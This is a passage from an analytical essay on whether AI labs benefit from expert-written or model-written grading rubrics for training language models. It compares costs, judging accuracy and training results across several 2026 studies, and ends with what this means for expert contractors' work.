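|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints | Surge, a seller | Surge | The untrained model |
| CoreCraft | Surge, a seller | Surge | The untrained model |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Scale AI, a seller | OpenAI and physicians | The same model trained with other rewards |
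| Qwen3.5 on 1,928 tasks | Mercor, a seller | Mercor | The untrained model |
| AdvancedIF | Meta, a buyer | Surge | The untrained model and other ways of adding up criteria |
| Query rewriting | Vanguard, a user | Compilers of a public question set | The same model trained with other rewards |

Repeating the training would show how much of each gain is luck. Mercor found that a model's score on the 480 APEX-Agents tasks could vary by one to three points between tests, so it averaged three tests. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in testing but not in training, where another run could produce a somewhat different model. Luck alone could easily explain a gain of two or three points, though it is unlikely to explain one of 11.

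To measure the value of expert tasks, a lab would also have to train the same model on other tasks, with the same number of attempts or for the same money. A comparison with the untrained model isn't enough. Mercor concludes that data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, because its best algorithmic change added 3.9 points while training as a whole added 10 to 12. But the 10 to 12 points are the gain over no training at all, so they don't show how much the choice of data mattered.

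Mercor calls its 1,928 tasks "off-the-shelf", which suggests it can sell them to several buyers. At the loan task's non-exclusive price of $318, the full set would cost about $613,000, or roughly $55,000 for each point Qwen3.5 gained. At the exclusive price of $1,433, each point would cost almost $250,000. A lab paying these prices would want to know how many points it could gain by spending the same money on cheaper tasks or more computing.

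Professionals could also compare the model's work from before and after training without knowing which is which. GDPval, which uses experts' judgments, comes closest to this. Robinson reports that GLM-4.7 equalled or beat a professional on 55.0% of tasks before training and 62.7% after, but this is from a single test run. For the loan tasks, 400 blind comparisons by credit analysts would measure how often they prefer the trained model's work to within about five percentage points. At an hour each and $90 an hour, the comparisons would cost $36,000, about 6% of the lower price for Mercor's tasks.

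## Comparing human-written tasks with model-written ones

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of clinician-written and model-written rubrics at Canvas Medical, whose software turns recorded medical appointments into notes. Clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each usable rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour, while OpenAI's o3 wrote one for about $0.02. If model-written rubrics trained models equally well, labs would have little reason to buy expert-written ones.

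### How a program writes a rubric

The simplest method is to show a model the brief and ask for criteria, but these are often too shallow to separate a strong answer from a weak one. Better methods test the criteria on sample answers. *Rubricon*, an October 2026 paper from the vendor Handshake AI, describes one of the more elaborate procedures. Applied to the loan memo, it would work like this:

1. A strong model writes five memos and a much weaker one writes three.
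2. The strong model reads the brief and its own memos, then drafts five rubrics.
3. A judge model marks all eight memos. For each criterion, the program subtracts the weak memos' pass rate from the strong memos' pass rate. It keeps the draft with the highest average difference.
4. The program adds criteria from the other drafts and from any part of the brief that the rubric has missed. Models also write deliberately bad memos, and memos designed to satisfy the current rubric. Another model looks for their faults, and the program turns those that the rubric overlooks into new criteria.
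5. The program deletes criteria that weak memos pass noticeably more often than strong ones, and criteria that an evasive memo could meet.
6. Steps 4 and 5 run once more.

Suppose two of the five strong memos cite the definition of earnings and none of the weak ones do. That criterion gets a difference of 0.4. A criterion that all eight memos meet gets zero, because it doesn't separate the strong memos from the weak ones.

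The procedure assumes that the stronger model's memos are better. In the loan example, the model accepts management's earnings in twelve of sixteen attempts. If all five strong memos contain that mistake, comparing them with weaker memos won't reveal it, and the rubric may require a ratio of 3.82. An analyst's memo could prevent this, and *Rubricon* can use one as an extra input.

The quality of the sample answers matters in other methods too. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI refined rubrics by comparing good answers. A model trained with the unrefined rubrics scored 30.0% on HealthBench. The score was 29.1% when each rubric was refined with one pair of answers from a weaker model, 31.6% with one pair from a stronger model, and 35.1% with four varied pairs of strong answers. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adds a criterion only when two answers have visible faults and the existing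 rubric catches none of them, so the rubric doesn't grow with every comparison.

Models can also write the whole task. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses a program to turn scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a passage that supports the answer and a weighted rubric. The model in training sees only the question, while the judge also sees the passage. A lab could do the same with public loan agreements and get thousands of questions about caps and definitions. The analyst's task would be harder to produce this way, because its difficulty comes from a second document that contradicts the agreement, and someone has to think of adding that document to the folder.

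### Judging answers with each kind of rubric

The best evidence for human rubrics comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, at City University of Hong Kong, Tencent and other institutions. *RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged two independent versions. The researchers then asked judge models to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, and with the human rubric.

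| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own. Writing more criteria didn't help the models. When the number of model-written criteria rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. It reached 64.5% with two human-written criteria and 72.7% with eight.

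The models' rubrics often checked the wrong things. The best of five rubric-writing methods recovered only 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched nothing in the human rubric. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required answers to ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed an answer that invented a rate of 3% and failed one that asked for the rate.

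The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that were likely to mislead a judge, for instance because the worse answer was longer or better formatted, which is why some judges did worse than guessing. The requests are mostly general chat, programming and science, not professional files. Labs have also released much stronger models since. But better procedures alone haven't closed the gap. Using GPT-5.1, *Rubricon* picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time on the same pairs, even when counting only pairs whose answers received clearly different rubric scores.

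The Canvas Medical study was more favourable to models. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians and o3 each wrote a rubric, and the researchers used every rubric to rank ten notes by Canvas's software. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order. For the first four versions of the software, tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between the two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's and o3's. For the last three versions, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between the clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and o3's.

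The change must have come from the notes, because o3 wrote only one rubric per case, although Shah and colleagues attribute it partly to better rubrics from the model. By the later versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, and the clinicians had trouble telling good notes apart. A lab whose model is already good at something might therefore lose little by using model-written rubrics, though it wouldn't learn much from them either.

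### Training on each kind of rubric

Rubrics can give different results in judging and in training, because a model may improve even if its rubric gets many close comparisons wrong. In the most direct training comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with rubrics from different sources, then tested it on 1,000 other prompts.

| What the model trained on | Score |
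|---|---|
| Experts' answers, by supervised fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| Model-written rubrics, without experts' answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on experts' answers | 35.9% |

Training on physicians' rubrics did no better than training on rubrics that a model derived from experts' answers, even though physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should have given the physicians' training rubrics an advantage. The 1.1-point difference is small enough to treat as a tie. Deriving rubrics from the experts' answers also worked far better than having the model copy those answers.

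It is less clear that the experts' answers were necessary. In a separate comparison on slightly more prompts, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without those answers gave 34.2%, almost the same as the physicians' rubrics. All of these results come from one small model and one lenient judge, GPT-4o-mini.

*Rubricon* used a newer model but compared two automatic methods of writing rubrics. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, one with Rubricon's rubrics and the other with rubrics from RRD, an earlier method that splits broad criteria into narrower ones. They used the physicians' rubrics only to test both copies, on 500 other prompts.

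The Rubricon copy scored 3.15 points higher than the RRD copy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.3 points. The paper describes this as a 4.5% improvement and reports that the Rubricon copy scored 20.5% higher than the untrained model. Those percentages imply scores of about 61 before training, 70 with RRD and 73 with Rubricon, so RRD, the older method, produced about three-quarters of the gain. The Rubricon copy also scored higher than the RRD copy when two other judge models marked the answers.

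No copy of the model was trained on the physicians' rubrics, although these already existed for all 1,204 training prompts. The experiment therefore shows that one automatic method beat another, but not how either compares with experts. Rubricon also had expert help, because it received an expert-written example answer for each HealthBench prompt.

*RubricArmor* (2026) has the same limitation, since it also compares automatic methods with each other. Its rubrics improved three small models on general chat tests, and one model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 6.57% higher than with the *Chasing the Tail* method.

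Surge AI's evidence for experts is no better controlled. Mehta and colleagues point out that their model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF from expert rubrics, while Meta's gained 6.7 from model-written ones. They call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled" because the starting models and training methods differed. Surge's model also started much lower, so it had more room to improve. Meta's result also relied on experts, because the model that wrote its rubrics had learned from expert rubrics.

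### Dividing the work

Experts can write general criteria once and let models adapt them to each task. In APTER, Wang and colleagues used 50 criteria from physicians to build rubrics for 14,713 medical questions. If each criterion took a physician eight hours at $150 an hour, the list would cost $60,000, or about $4 per question.

They compared training on these rubrics with training on rubrics from existing datasets, whose makers had built each one separately. They also tested the expert-based rubrics before and after other models revised them.

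| Rubrics | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | HealthBench sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built separately for each question | 89.7 | 33.0 | 57.6 | 47.3 |
| Based on experts' criteria, first version | 86.9 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 48.2 |
| Based on experts' criteria, after revision | 90.9 | 41.6 | 59.0 | 50.5 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the first and last rows to the experts' criteria. But the unrevised rubrics used the same criteria and beat the separately built ones on only two of the four tests. Much of the benefit seems to come from the models' revision of the rubrics. A fairer test would put the separately built rubrics through the same revision.

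A lab can also keep a library of expert rubrics and show the model the most similar ones before it writes a new rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that this made medical rubrics more like physicians' own, though models still had trouble reproducing the detailed clinical criteria. The analyst's rubrics for fifty earlier loans could serve as such examples.

#### Models draft and experts correct

Test builders often do the opposite and have experts correct what models draft. For *Xpertbench* (2026), models drafted rubrics from experts' reference answers. Experts then rewrote the criteria and gave each a weight from 1 to 10, and senior colleagues checked about 30% of the tasks. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of editing PowerPoint files, used models to draft both the criteria and the programs that check them. Six experts then spent about 150 hours on two rounds of corrections.

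None of these projects timed the same experts writing similar rubrics from scratch, so the time saved is unknown. Canvas Medical could have measured it, since clinicians could start from either an empty or a partly filled rubric, but Shah and colleagues report only the overall average. *Rubricon* claims "enormous time-savings" from editing automatic drafts but gives no measurement.

Even a large cut in the time spent on the rubric may not make the task much cheaper. Suppose the analyst spends two of her eight hours writing the loan rubric, and a model's draft cuts that to half an hour. The price of the task falls 19%, from $1,433 to $1,164. She still has to choose the case, prepare the files and work out the answer, preferably before she reads the model's draft.

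Experts' rubrics need checking as well. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 expert rubrics from GDPval and a test of command-line work. Ten gave more weight to requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential. The researchers, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, also planted nine kinds of fault in sound rubrics. Their program correctly identified the kind of fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a leading model asked directly.

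#### Adjusting the weights during training

An expert weights criteria by how much they matter in a finished memo, which may not match what the model can learn next. The model learns nothing from a criterion that all sixteen loan memos meet, however important it is. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called POW3R, which gives more weight during training to criteria that some attempts meet and others miss. The expert's original weights still determine the final score.

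*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) reports that in the POW3R experiments, the model already met 17% to 26% of the criteria and could not meet another 20% to 33%. Between a third and three-fifths of the criteria therefore contributed nothing to training at any given moment. Tyagi and colleagues at Scale AI report that POW3R beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In a later test by other researchers, reported in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), it beat ordinary training by only about 0.9 points, so its main benefit may be that training takes less computing. It also keeps expert rubrics useful for longer, since criteria the model cannot meet at first can start to count later in training.

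### What an equal budget would buy

None of these studies compares experts and models on the same budget. Gunjal and colleagues kept the number of prompts the same, but at Canvas Medical's prices, 3,500 rubrics would cost about $103,000 from clinicians and $70 from o3. A lab that chose the o3 rubrics could spend the difference on more prompts, more attempts or a better judge.

For medical questions like those in HealthBench, the cheap rubrics would probably do better than the experts' rubrics at equal cost, because they came close even without the extra spending. The loan memo is different because a model that usually misses the cap will also tend to write rubrics that miss it, and $103,000 would just buy five million of them. The experts' advantage should be largest on tasks that models can't yet solve, and HealthBench comparisons do little to test this.

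A useful experiment would spend $100,000 each on expert rubrics, automatic rubrics and automatic drafts that experts correct, with each budget covering both computing and labour. Professionals would then compare the work of the three trained models without knowing which model produced it. Grading the work with either kind of rubric instead would favour the model trained on that kind.

### Will labs need fewer experts?

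Contractors who expect the work to shrink have already seen it happen, as the linguist in Dzieza's article did when his questions became too easy for the model. Automatic rubrics could reduce demand further by replacing the routine part of the remaining work.

Vendors expect experts to move to work that is longer, rarer or harder to judge. Mercor still plans to take on far more contractors, a plan that would also appeal to investors. *Rubricon* argues that experts should always review the results, because as models get better at writing rubrics, the flaws in their answers will also become subtler. Handshake AI, which published the paper, sells experts' time and would benefit from continued demand for it.

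Both forecasts can be right for a while, because harder tasks take more hours. When the linguist's output fell by about two-thirds, a lab that wanted the same number of rubrics would have needed three times as many of his hours. Demand for his work could therefore rise steeply just before it disappeared. Mercor's rapid growth in 2026 is weak evidence about any one profession, since the company can replace linguists with physicians and still report more hours. Separate figures for writing and reviewing hours in each field would be much more informative, but vendors don't publish them.

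Longer tasks would also change who gets the work. A loan task that took the analyst four weeks instead of eight hours would cost about $28,700 by the earlier formula, and having a second analyst solve it blind would double that. At those prices, a lab would buy far fewer tasks and want people it already trusted. A contractor paid by the task could lose a month's income if a reviewer rejected her draft, so vendors would probably have to offer salaries or payments in stages. Tasks that require rarer expertise would exclude even more people. An expert on aircraft leases written in Portuguese might be busy for months, while thousands of analysts who can read an ordinary loan agreement would have nothing to write.
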